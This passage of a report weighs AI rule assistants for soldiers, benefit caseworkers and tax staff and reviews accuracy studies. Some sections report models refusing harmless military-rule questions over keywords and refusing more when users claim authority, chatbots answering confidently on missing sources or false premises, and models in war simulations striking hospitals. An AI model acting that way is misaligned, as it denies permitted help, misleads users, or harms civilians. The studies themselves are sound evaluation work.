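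- make sure that the tools do not displace other ways of getting at the law, and keep offering help from a person;
- put users in touch with a person when a tool cannot answer;
- be open about the limits of the advice where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts;
- link to the underlying statutes, rules and decisions where practicable, and give the date of the last update.

ACUS wrote this for tools that serve the public, but most of it would also suit tools that serve staff. The exception is contact with a person, which is impossible for a platoon without communications.

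This evidence is dated, because none of the tools that Blank and Osofsky studied wrote its own answers. A language model could ask the swimmer's parents about injuries, or explain the exception and let them check the letter. Zelenak's *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance* reports that in April 2025, free ChatGPT correctly told a person who sold magazine subscriptions when to expect a particular tax form. This was a common question that the IRS tool did not cover, though the answer was easy to look up. One disadvantage of language models is that an agency cannot read every answer before release, as it can with a decision tree. An agency that wants short answers and contented users can also get simplexity from a language model by instructing it to be brief.

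Human experts are also an imperfect alternative. When Cauble asked 143 professional tax preparers what they would consult on a client's question, about 59 per cent named informal IRS guidance or the IRS website, so simplified law reaches paying clients too. She also cites an analysis of 1999 tax returns that claimed a credit for low-paid workers. The IRS changed the amount on 51 per cent of the returns that people had prepared themselves, 45 per cent of those from accountants and attorneys, and 72 per cent of those from enrolled agents, another licensed group. Professionals may get harder cases, so these figures don't show which preparers are more accurate. But they do suggest that an assistant should be compared with the experts people actually get.

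### A tool can become the reason to leave the gap open

Opponents fear that using an assistant as a stopgap for missing experts will make their absence permanent. When a legal post is empty, commanders complain and somebody may eventually fill it. Once an assistant is answering their questions, the complaints may stop, and leaving the post empty may start to look like a way to save money.

The IRS is the best-documented case of something similar. In a 2021 review for Jotwell, an online law journal, Kristin Hickman describes how the agency, after deep budget cuts, reduced the public's access to its staff and steered people to the Interactive Tax Assistant. Blank and Osofsky report that IRS staff answered only 11 per cent of the calls they received in 2021. The IRS has endorsed more automation in response. Cauble notes that by the end of May 2025, the programmes that help with tax filing had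 lost between 17 and 19 per cent of their staff. She fears that people who reach a human will find it harder to get one who knows enough to recognise an unusual case.

In all of these cases, funding was cut before the tool was introduced. The tool may have made the cuts easier to accept, but that is difficult to prove. Emma's history is evidence against it. Immigration officials launched Emma in 2015 partly to relieve call centres that received more than a million calls a month, but it did not substantially reduce the calls or free staff for harder questions. GenAI.mil also cannot explain why the Justice Department borrowed military lawyers in 2025, because the platform opened only that December.

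AI may come to replace human work more directly in welfare offices. Medicaid and SNAP will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks from 2027. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, Allison Buffett of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, says that states are giving some of the time-consuming work to AI rather than to government workers. States might otherwise have hired people for this new work, so AI can take the place of caseworkers even if none of them lose their jobs.

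Axios also describes a lawsuit over an algorithm that Arkansas used to set hours of home care under Medicaid. Kevin De Liban, who brought the case, found that for more than a year and a half the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked". A state that cannot explain its own system is badly placed to notice when it goes wrong. An office that let its policy specialists go and relied on a rule assistant would have the same problem, even though the Arkansas algorithm allocated care and did not answer questions about rules.

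People who keep their jobs can lose skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the aid, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in workload or patients could account for some of the fall.

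Learners may be at greater risk, because they have not yet acquired the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it averaged 67 per cent. How people used the assistant seemed to matter, since participants who asked it to explain things did better than those who had it do the work.

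Neither study involved law, soldiers or caseworkers. But if the effect carries over, a lieutenant who has asked an assistant about the law in every exercise may remember less of it in war, when the network may also fail. Junior judge advocates also learn their trade partly by answering routine questions, the ones agencies most want to automate.

For lookups, supporters can fairly answer that forgetting the rules matters little, since staff can check the text on purchase cards without having memorised it. They can also point out that withholding an assistant does not restore a post that a legislature has cut, and that it makes today's claimants bear the consequences of a staffing decision made elsewhere. The underlying disagreement is about what agencies would have done without the tool. Settling it would require comparing the number of specialist posts in similar offices before and after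 an assistant is introduced, which usage figures do not include.

### Other ways to fill the gap

The comparison between an assistant and a guess also assumes that a guess is the only alternative. Opponents can name several others.

Training of the kind Smith proposes in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin works without a network and prepares officers to weigh a case as well as recite a rule. It can replace advice on the main prohibitions and on situations the unit has rehearsed, but it cannot keep a caseworker up to date on a dozen programmes, and people forget what they seldom use.

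Legislators and agencies could also make the rules clearer. Blank and Osofsky distinguish simplexity from real simplicity, which requires lawmakers to remove the complicated provisions themselves. If SNAP and Medicaid counted households in the same way, many mistakes would disappear, along with the need for advice about them. But some laws are vague for a reason. Congress appears to have left the tax deduction for medical expenses open so that courts could consider individual cases. An army could give its soldiers a clear order never to fire on a food store, but enemy observers could then use the roof safely. Clear rules also take years to pass, and the people who need the advice have no power to write them.

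Experts can clear some decisions in advance, while they can still be reached. The IRS does this with letter rulings, in which a taxpayer describes a planned transaction in full, sets out the law and pays a fee. If the IRS agrees, the taxpayer can generally rely on the ruling, provided the description was complete and the transaction goes ahead as described. Cauble values the full disclosure because it gives the agency a real chance to notice what is unusual about a case. A judge advocate could likewise go through the map with a platoon before it leaves and mark which buildings it may fire on, with which weapons and on whose approval. Advance clearance fails when the facts change, for example when observers climb onto a roof that nobody had discussed.

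An expert on call comes closest to fully replacing an assistant, because an expert can ask questions back and hear hesitation in the answers. The supply sergeant and the caseworker both have working telephones, so a properly staffed line could do most of what an assistant does for them, though more slowly and at a higher cost per question. The IRS helpline was understaffed in 2021, and even the callers who got through waited twenty minutes on average. That wait is tolerable for someone with a question about a tax return, but not for a caseworker with a claimant across the desk.

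Supporters reply that an agency can do all of this and still provide an assistant, which is true as long as the budget covers both. A platoon that has lost its communications has fewer options. It cannot use a telephone line, so it has only its training, its orders and whatever a lawyer cleared before it left. An assistant that runs on the platoon's own equipment could add the text of rules that nobody remembers. The remaining questions would mostly be ones that no one foresaw and no rule settles, like the one about the grain store, and an assistant's verdict deserves the least trust on those.

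## The case for limited, checked use

People who hold a third view accept that a platoon without a lawyer needs help, but also that a chatbot's verdict on the grain store would be dangerous. They want AI assistants to help staff find rules and work out what to ask. Before anyone acts on an answer, they want a qualified person to check it and stand behind it. They would relax that requirement only when little is at stake.

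### What lawyers wanted from a chatbot

In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues asked 20 legal experts how a chatbot should respond to members of the public with legal problems. The experts were attorneys, law teachers, law students and a researcher, nearly all in the United States. They met in seven online workshops in August 2023, with funding from OpenAI.

The researchers prepared 33 sample cases on family, housing, employment and criminal law, partly from a legal advice forum on Reddit and partly from one team member's practice. Each expert picked a few cases and chose among seven ways for the chatbot to respond. From mildest to strongest, these were a content warning, a refusal (with or without sympathy), a list of relevant laws, help working through the question, help working through possible outcomes, and a recommendation on what to do. Nobody chose the content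 warning, few chose the recommendation, and most votes went to the options in between.

The experts then explained their choices to one another. Cheong and colleagues sorted the considerations they raised into four dimensions:

- **The user:** where the person lives, how much law they know, what help they can get, and whether their account is reliable.
- **The query:** the facts, the area of law, and the kind of answer the person wants.
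- **The AI system:** its accuracy, its grasp of local circumstances, whether conversations stay confidential, and whether anyone answers for bad advice.
- **The impact:** what could happen to the user and to other people, who in the grain store case would include the villagers.

Missing facts bothered the experts most when they discussed definite opinions. One was "so nervous" about a chatbot advising on so little information. Lawyers spend much of a first meeting drawing out facts and finding the right questions to ask, and several experts thought a chatbot could do some of this by asking follow-up questions. One also pointed out that a patient usually needs a professional to carry out medical treatment, while someone with legal advice can act on it at once, for example by firing an employee. A lieutenant with a mortar can also act immediately on advice.

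Most of the experts accepted legal information but were wary of legal opinion. A chatbot could tell people that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but it should not tell someone who drank and fell asleep in the driver's seat in a parking lot whether they broke that law. Texas courts have a similar rule for their staff, who may explain how to file a small claim but may not say whether a different kind of lawsuit would be better. Under this approach, an assistant could answer lookup questions but not application or judgement questions, so it could not even advise on the claimant's taxi fares.

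The line is hard to keep to because a chatbot has to decide which facts matter before it can ask useful follow-up questions, and one expert objected that this was already making it "become your lawyer". The line comes partly from American rules on who may practise law, which protect lawyers' business as well as the public. An agency that gives an assistant to its own staff should care more about whether the answers are right than about whether they cross this line.

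This was a small study of opinions about the systems of its day, such as GPT-4, and the researchers expected that better technology might change those opinions. Experts who used AI more in daily life were more open to tailored answers, though 20 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### What chatbots do now

Chatbots have since moved away from what these lawyers wanted. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. They took 65 court cases about people accused of practising law without a licence and turned each into a conversation with three requests for help. About 58 per cent of the responses contained the kind of advice that courts reserve for lawyers, and newer models gave it more often. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, gave it 36 percentage points more often than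 Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic stopped treating legal advice as a hazard in the document that sets out how its models should behave.

Newer models also seemed to refer users to lawyers less often, but that trend could be due to chance. The drop within a conversation was much clearer. In the typical model, referrals fell by about 13 percentage points from the first response to the second.

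Four attorneys each reviewed ten of the conversations, and their comments matter more for the third view than the percentages do. The chatbots often failed to ask for facts. After a car accident, for instance, they did not ask about neurological injuries, even though clients tend to mention only broken bones. They also accepted the user's idea of the problem. When a homeowner asked how to stop a forced sale, several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, suggested steps such as bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney would have started with the owner's finances and whether a delay would help.

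The chatbots did badly at the task the workshop lawyers most wanted to give them, which is a real problem for a view that relies on assistants to frame questions. The problem may be fixable, since these were general-purpose chatbots, some of them old or small, and nobody had told them to interview the user first. The requests were also written to draw out legal advice. No one has tested whether a lawyer's list of questions, built into a rule assistant, would satisfy the attorneys.

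### What official policies require

Early military guidance was cautious. The Department of the Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) treated generative AI as fallible and called for a robust review process. Breaking Defense's *‘Distrust and verify’* (2025) describes December 2024 guidance in which the Marine Corps told commands to set up task forces to evaluate promising uses. DeLaCerda, an Air Force legal adviser, writes in *Large Language Models* that the Navy had gone further in September 2023 and recommended against any operational use of commercial models. But that was more than two years before GenAI.mil offered commercial models to the whole Defense Department.

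Civilian policy is more exact about what counts as a review. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the White House budget office, sets the general rules for federal agencies. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, assess its impact, provide human oversight, and offer remedies or appeals, according to the National Law Review.

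In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) applied those rules to hiring. Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, and wants agencies to use more AI. The memo covers several tasks that involve applying a rule to a particular case, such as deciding whether an applicant meets the minimum qualifications or qualifies for veterans' preference. AI may find and summarise the relevant documents, and Kupor generally does not count this use as high-impact if an official then reviews the documents and uses them to justify the decision.

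An official reviewing the AI's output must be able to reach the same result from the source documents. Merely signing off on the output does not count as review. Agencies must also establish accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to decisions that remove an applicant from consideration, and applicants must still be able to ask for reconsideration. However, agencies can ask their own chief AI officer to waive requirements for high-impact uses.

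The memo is guidance on federal hiring, and states run SNAP, so it does not govern the caseworker with the taxi receipts. But its test suits that decision well. The caseworker would read the receipts and the deduction rule, work out the $25, and record those documents as the reason for the decision.

### Sorting questions by kind and by consequence

The third view needs some way to decide which answers require verification. The kind of question matters, and so does whether anyone can undo a mistake. Together they give a rough set of permissions:

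| Kind of question | A mistake can be undone | A mistake cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | *May this purchase go on a unit card?* The sergeant may act on the answer after reading the cited rule. | *Whose approval does this strike need?* The assistant may show the order. The officer must follow its wording, not a summary. |
| Application | *May this benefit claimant deduct travel to a doctor?* The assistant may ask for missing facts and draft the calculation. The caseworker checks it against the file, and a specialist checks refusals. | *Has this immigrant missed the deadline to contest deportation?* The assistant may collect the dates and find the rule. A qualified person must verify the answer before anyone acts on it. |
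| Judgement | *Did the claimant have a good reason for missing an interview?* The assistant may list things to consider. The caseworker decides and records why. | *May the unit fire on the grain store?* The assistant may supply the rules and questions that a lawyer wrote in advance. It gives no verdict. |

The specialist checks refusals of the deduction because a claimant who has never heard of it will not notice a mistaken refusal, and a mistake can be corrected only if somebody notices it.

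A non-expert sorting these questions may also put one in the wrong category. The coffee maker question looks like a simple lookup, but it requires judgement if the machine is for a clinic waiting room. Developers could do part of the sorting by limiting an assistant to one subject, such as purchase cards, and having it decline all other questions. That is more reliable than expecting each user to recognise a judgement question, although it leaves more questions unanswered.

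A more serious weakness is that the table treats silence as safe, although waiting may cause deaths that nobody can undo. When acting and waiting can both do permanent harm, the right-hand column shows only how careful the assistant should be, and the lieutenant still has to choose between them.

### When the required checker is the missing expert

The main objection to this view is that people who cannot reach an expert cannot follow advice to consult one. A platoon without a radio, for example, cannot act on a referral to a judge advocate. The workshop lawyers noticed a version of this problem and thought a chatbot should consider what help its user could actually get, because an unrealistic recommendation would serve that person poorly.

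Even with a working network, there are too many users for lawyers to check every answer. Graham reported that two million people used GenAI.mil in a single week. If each had asked one question about a rule, and a lawyer needed five minutes to check each answer, the checking would have taken about 167,000 hours, or a week's work for more than 4,000 full-time lawyers. According to Ioanes, the Justice Department borrowed roughly 600 military lawyers, about a seventh of that number. Most users probably ask about other things, but even one rule question for every ten users would occupy more than 400 lawyers. The third view therefore depends on identifying the questions that most need review.

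Holders of this view have two replies. One is that the assistant should not give an answer if nobody qualified can check it and a mistake would be permanent. DeLaCerda thinks avoiding language models may be the most prudent course in many cases, but adds that lawyers who avoid them may eventually fail in their duty of competence. That advice is for military lawyers, who have to consider confidentiality rules, not for a lieutenant under fire.

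Escher and colleagues offer a more general argument for a ban. Bad advice can lead to deportation or the loss of a home, so they think it is not enough to assert that a chatbot is better than nothing. That seems a fair demand where mistakes are permanent, since more harmful mistakes raise the break-even accuracy, to about 93 per cent in the earlier example. But they did not compare people who used a chatbot with people who had no help, so their audit doesn't show that having no help is better.

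A ban also leaves the lieutenant with the same decision and less information. Some people would ignore it and ask whatever chatbot they could reach. A narrower ban is easier to defend. It would stop the assistant from giving a verdict on the grain store but let it show the rules and the lawyer's questions. The lawyer would have checked this material before the unit left, when there was time.

The other reply is to find checks that do not need an expert on the spot, such as approving common answers in advance, sampling answers afterwards, or having users compare an answer with its source. Kupor's memo shows how far an agency can take this, since its reviewer is an authorised official who need not be a lawyer. But that official has the complete file and can apply the standard without the AI, and anyone who can do that needs the assistant mainly to save time. The sergeant can check an answer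 about the purchase card by reading the cited rule, but the lieutenant can read every cited rule about the grain store and still not know whether the harm to the village would be excessive. A lawyer who reviews the lieutenant's answer a week later will be too late to change what happened.

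## How often the assistants get rules right

Error rates in published tests range from 5 per cent to more than 40 per cent, largely because the tests involve different tasks. Models are good at recognising what a single rule says, but do worse when exceptions and personal circumstances matter. The tests on the use of force don't measure advice.

### Questions with one rule behind them

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models know US military rules. Its 519 multiple-choice questions come from the *Law of War Manual*, Marine Corps teaching material on rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers matters such as officers' financial disclosures. For each question, the researchers gave an AI model the exact text of one clause and had it write the question and three possible answers. People then checked that the clause supported the right answer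 and excluded the other two.

The researchers put the questions to 21 models, which had no documents to consult. Scores ran from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Random guessing would get a third right. Even the stronger models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on questions of moral responsibility.

One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct option is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. The wrong options are that any civilian death rules out an attack, and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model can pick the correct option without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, but the lieutenant at the grain store would need to know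 that.

Only six models refused any questions, and they refused between 0.4 and 1.7 per cent, but these included questions that soldiers may need answered. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined questions about weapons control status, the orders that set when a unit may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their filters against violence. Qwen 3 Next 80B declined questions about the law of neutrality. These faults would not stop an assistant from answering questions about financial disclosure.

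Explaining the reason for a request may not help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports that four small models refused harmless requests more often when the user began by claiming official authority.

ARMOR 2025 tests what models learned in training, but most rule assistants use retrieval, in which software picks out relevant passages and gives them to the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini, 2025) measured how much retrieval helps with multiple-choice questions on the international rules for sharing radio frequencies. GPT-4o answered 59.0 per cent correctly on its own, 59.6 per cent with whole documents pasted in, and 70.9 per cent with retrieval.

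At its best setting, the search found the right passage about 97 per cent of the time, so failed searches could explain only about 3 of the remaining 29 percentage points of error. In most other cases, either the model had the passage and still chose the wrong answer, or the question was faulty. Some questions probably were faulty, because an older AI model wrote them, a second model screened them, and people removed only the obviously illogical ones. The researchers also counted a search as successful if its results overlapped enough with the reference text, so the decisive sentence could still have been missing from those results.

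#### Why real questions are harder

A question written from a single clause is easier than a real one. It tends to use the rule's own words, which makes the rule easier to find. It also includes all the relevant facts and lists the right answer among the options, and no other rule changes that answer.

The sergeant's question about the coffee maker has none of these advantages. The sergeant doesn't use the regulation's words or mention the clinic waiting room, and the answer may depend on the local commander's supplement.

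People who go to court without a lawyer often describe their problem in everyday words or start from a popular misconception about the law. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that the model builds its answer on the mistaken premise. Retrieval doesn't remove the difficulty. According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), finding the right authority remains hard when the answer depends on facts, exceptions and which rule outranks another.

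The 95 per cent score in ARMOR 2025 therefore better describes what those models could do under good conditions than how a unit's own assistant will perform. Johns and colleagues likewise treat a high score as evidence only of competence on structured questions.

### Rules applied to people's circumstances

#### GOV.UK Chat

Some of the best figures on real questions come from GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for the British public. In two pilots over 18 months, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76 per cent when first measured to 90 per cent. The team credits its own data scientists and better underlying models.

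Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers. They rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards for published government guidance. Many of the inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question.

The effect of a partial answer depends on what is missing. Suppose a caseworker asks about the 67-year-old's taxi fares, and the assistant explains the medical deduction correctly but omits that costs paid by an insurer don't count. The caseworker may then grant a deduction that the claimant should not have.

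GOV.UK Chat now answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 per cent accuracy figure refers to the answers it gives, then out of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. Inaccurate answers are more worrying than missing ones, because users who get no answer know that they must look elsewhere. The answer rate was a problem in the first pilot, when the assistant could not interpret how some people phrased their questions. The team responded by having it ask for clarification, which the lawyers in Cheong and colleagues' workshops also wanted from a chatbot.

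The team evaluated its own product, which draws on guidance already written for the general public. An assistant working from a procurement regulation has harder source material.

#### The Georgetown experiments

Incomplete answers were also the main weakness when researchers at Georgetown University tested models on SNAP and Medicaid rules in 2024 and early 2025. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments, most of them with GPT-4o. In one, the team used retrieval to give the model state policy manuals, then gave it 19 prompts about each of 12 state programmes. Two reviewers scored the 228 answers from 1 to 5.

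For SNAP, the average accuracy score ranged from 4.2 to 4.8 depending on the state, but completeness ranged from 1.7 to 3.2. No answer about SNAP in Michigan scored 4 or 5 for completeness.

The worst answer was wrong as well as incomplete. When asked who is eligible for SNAP in Georgia, the model listed being between 53 and 59 years old, being fit for employment, enrolling in a work programme and already receiving SNAP. It seems to have presented the conditions for the work programme as the conditions for food assistance. The Georgetown team noticed that chatbots often gave wrong information in a confident tone, which would mislead readers who don't know the subject.

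In another experiment, the team asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right, but it did well on citizenship and work requirements, which are largely the same across the country. When it could retrieve documents, it got nearly every value right.

One of the few exceptions was Georgia's certification period, the time a household stays approved before it must renew. The relevant text was missing from the collection, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Digital Government Hub explains that a model with retrieval relies heavily on the passages it receives and tends to answer as if they contain the answer. A unit with its own local supplement therefore has good reason to check what is in the collection before considering which model to use.

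The two reviewers were not experts in the states' policies, and the retrieval was simple by current standards. Completeness scores were low partly because several prompts asked for a whole programme's eligibility rules in one short summary, while a caseworker usually asks a narrower question.

#### Legal research tools

Companies sell AI research tools to lawyers, who can check the results. A Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues is still the usual reference on the tools' reliability. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) recounts that the study found errors in about one query in six, even though the tools used retrieval.

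A newer Stanford study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), found much higher error rates on a harder task. The researchers put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states to two commercial tools and to STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid SNAP benefits from a person's unemployment payments. The answer key came from a survey that takes teams of federal lawyers more than six months to compile.

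| Tool | Correct answers | Provisions found, out of those that exist | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, with the answer key corrected | 92% | 89% | 94% |

Tossing a coin would get about half of the answers right. The two commercial tools have similar overall scores but make opposite mistakes. Westlaw AI often reported provisions that were not in the answer key, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions that were. If the provision gives people a benefit, an agency relying on Westlaw AI would promise it to people who aren't entitled to it, and an agency relying on Lexis+ AI would turn away people who qualify. An agency can't learn which mistake to expect from an overall accuracy figure.

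The last row of the table comes from checking STARA's apparent mistakes against the statutes. Many turned out to be provisions that the government's lawyers had missed, including laws or programmes in five states that help unemployed people start a business. The researchers did not have the resources to check the commercial tools' results in the same way, so those scores might also rise if corrected. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background to each question.

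STARA's advantage seems to come from how it prepares the documents. Before searching, it attaches to each provision the definitions, cross-references and parent sections that affect its meaning, to keep each rule together with its exceptions. Developers of military rule assistants could do the same with their regulations.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite real cases that don't support the stated principle. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that contained invented citations, with the number growing from year to year. That total doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many other filings used AI without such a mistake.

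### Judgement about the use of force

Two studies come closer to the grain store, but neither measures the quality of advice.

In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested whether models refuse to help with war crimes. They wrote 322 requests that openly violate the law of armed conflict, based on the 161 customary rules that the ICRC has identified. One request was for ways to disguise combatants as civilians. Of the eight models tested, which dated from late 2024 and early 2025, Mistral Large refused the fewest requests (88.8 per cent) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all of them.

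The models differed far more in how often they explained their refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99 per cent of the requests but gave an explanation in fewer than 8 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model gave more explanations when it had a standing instruction to mention the relevant law. With that instruction, the share of refusals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained rose from a quarter to nearly all. This improvement is easy to make and important for soldiers, who need to know what makes an order unlawful if they are going to challenge it.

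But these requests are obviously unlawful, so refusing them takes no judgement. A model that refused every question about war would score 100 per cent on this test but would be useless to the lieutenant, whose proposed attack may well be lawful.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models in 90 simulated wars. In each, a single model played six invented countries for 14 turns. Every turn, the model chose three actions for each country from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to missile strikes. The strike options included five on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

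All three models attacked civilian targets. Gemini 2.5 did so at least once in 16.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 per cent. These strikes were a small share of all actions, with Llama 3.1 averaging 3.5 per simulation out of a possible 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3). But the low rate is not very reassuring, because deliberately attacking a hospital or a refugee camp breaches a basic prohibition.

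The simulations also became more violent over time. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on past conflicts. The average figure for the targets that models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Single-question tests would miss this increase, which is a reason to test assistants over long conversations as well.

The models in these simulations played governments, and nobody asked them whether a strike was lawful. A model that bombs a hospital in a game might still tell an officer that doing so is a crime. Drinkall does not claim to know the correct choices and had no human players for comparison. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The results are a reason not to let these models propose targets on their own, but they provide little evidence of how well an assistant would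 answer questions about rules.

A proper test of advice would give the same incomplete scenario to an assistant and several military lawyers. Other lawyers would then grade the responses without knowing who wrote them. They would look at which facts each adviser asked for, whether the adviser raised alternatives such as moving the platoon, and whether the conclusion was defensible. Since competent lawyers can disagree about the grain store, the graders would have to accept more than one conclusion.

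### Right once and right every time

An average score doesn't show whether an assistant answers the same question consistently. In the Stanford study, for example, Lexis+ AI sometimes answered differently when the user asked about a few selected states instead of all 50, although its overall accuracy was about the same.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 models, including some of the newest. They used 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or answering a familiar riddle with one detail changed. The tasks come in 136 groups of four that share the same logic but differ in names, layout or sentence order. Each model tried every task six times.

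From those six tries, the researchers calculated the chance that four tries at the same task would all be right. If a model is right *c* times out of six, the chance is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83 per cent on the usual measure but only 5/15, or 33 per cent, on this one. The strictest score is the chance that all 16 tries succeed across the four versions of a task, calculated by multiplying the results for each version.

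The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the tasks correctly on a single try. On the strictest measure, they scored 80.5 to 92.4 per cent.

The models' mistakes cluster on particular wordings, so they got all 16 answers right more often than they would have if the mistakes were independent. With an independent 3 per cent chance of error on each answer, all 16 would be right only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try and 97.5 per cent of the time on all four tries at the same wording, but it got all four versions of a question right only 92.4 per cent of the time. Its mistakes would therefore often have shown up when a question was reworded, but rarely when it was repeated word for word.

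These percentages do not apply directly to rule assistants, because the researchers kept only tasks that some model had already failed, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On tasks with text alone, the top nine models scored between 83 and 97 per cent on the strictest measure. Individual volunteers answered 91 per cent of the original tasks correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try.

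In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that had changed. This type of mistake would matter for rules, because an assistant could give the Army-wide rule to a soldier whose commander has issued a stricter one.

Small error rates also add up over a working day. If errors are independent, a caseworker who asks ten questions of an assistant that is right 97 per cent of the time has about a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. At GOV.UK Chat's 90 per cent, the chance is about 65 per cent. A single striking answer, such as the one GenAI.mil gave about the boat strike, is a poor guide to what the next user would see.

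Reliability also depends on how long the model is allowed to work on an answer. When Kelly and colleagues set Gemini 4 Carbon to a low level of reasoning effort, its score on the strictest measure fell from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent. The Government Digital Service chose accuracy over speed and accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds. An agency that advertises instant answers may be giving up some reliability, and its staff would have no way to tell.

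### Old models and new ones

Most of these results come from models that few agencies would choose today. The Georgetown and radio studies relied mainly on GPT-4o or weaker models. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in ARMOR 2025 were GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, both among those companies' smaller models. Nobody appears to have repeated these tests, Drinkall's simulations or the work of Mavi and colleagues with the leading models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* covers those models but has no questions about regulations.

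Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent for compliance with the law of armed conflict in *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of 136 military scenarios. Escher and colleagues' audit included models from the summer of 2026, but it measured how often they gave legal advice, not how often the advice was wrong.

Current models would almost certainly do better on the Georgetown questions than GPT-4o did, as GOV.UK Chat's improvement also suggests. But *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI tools, notes that hallucination rates did not fall with every new generation of models.

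A better model cannot fix every error either. It might detect that the text on Georgia's certification period was missing and decline to answer, but users could not rely on it to supply the rule. It also cannot take into account that an insurer paid for the taxis unless someone mentions it.

Shoker and Dorsey (2026) write in *Testing the Limits* that the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or support for military decisions. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. The two also doubt that tests in calm conditions can predict how a system will perform in a hierarchy where staff may have seconds to consider an output.

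The Pentagon gave no accuracy figures when it launched GenAI.mil, and the Army gave none in its account of SSG Star. Either could run its own test fairly cheaply. The test would need a few hundred real questions from staff, each in several wordings, with answers that specialists have agreed on, and it could be repeated whenever the model or the documents change. It should also record how often staff answer the same questions correctly without help, because the break-even accuracy depends on that figure and none of the tests of rules described here measured it.

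## What changes when the assistant must work offline

A unit that has lost contact with its lawyer has usually lost contact with the data centre too, so it cannot use GenAI.mil. An assistant that runs on the platoon's own equipment needs a smaller, usually weaker model, and it has only the rules that somebody loaded before the unit left.

### Fitting a model onto a laptop

A model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The computer has to hold them in memory while it answers, preferably in the fast memory of its graphics processor. Developers usually start with 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. At that precision, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes, and one with 20 billion takes up about 40. Gaming laptops often have 8 to 16 gigabytes of graphics memory.

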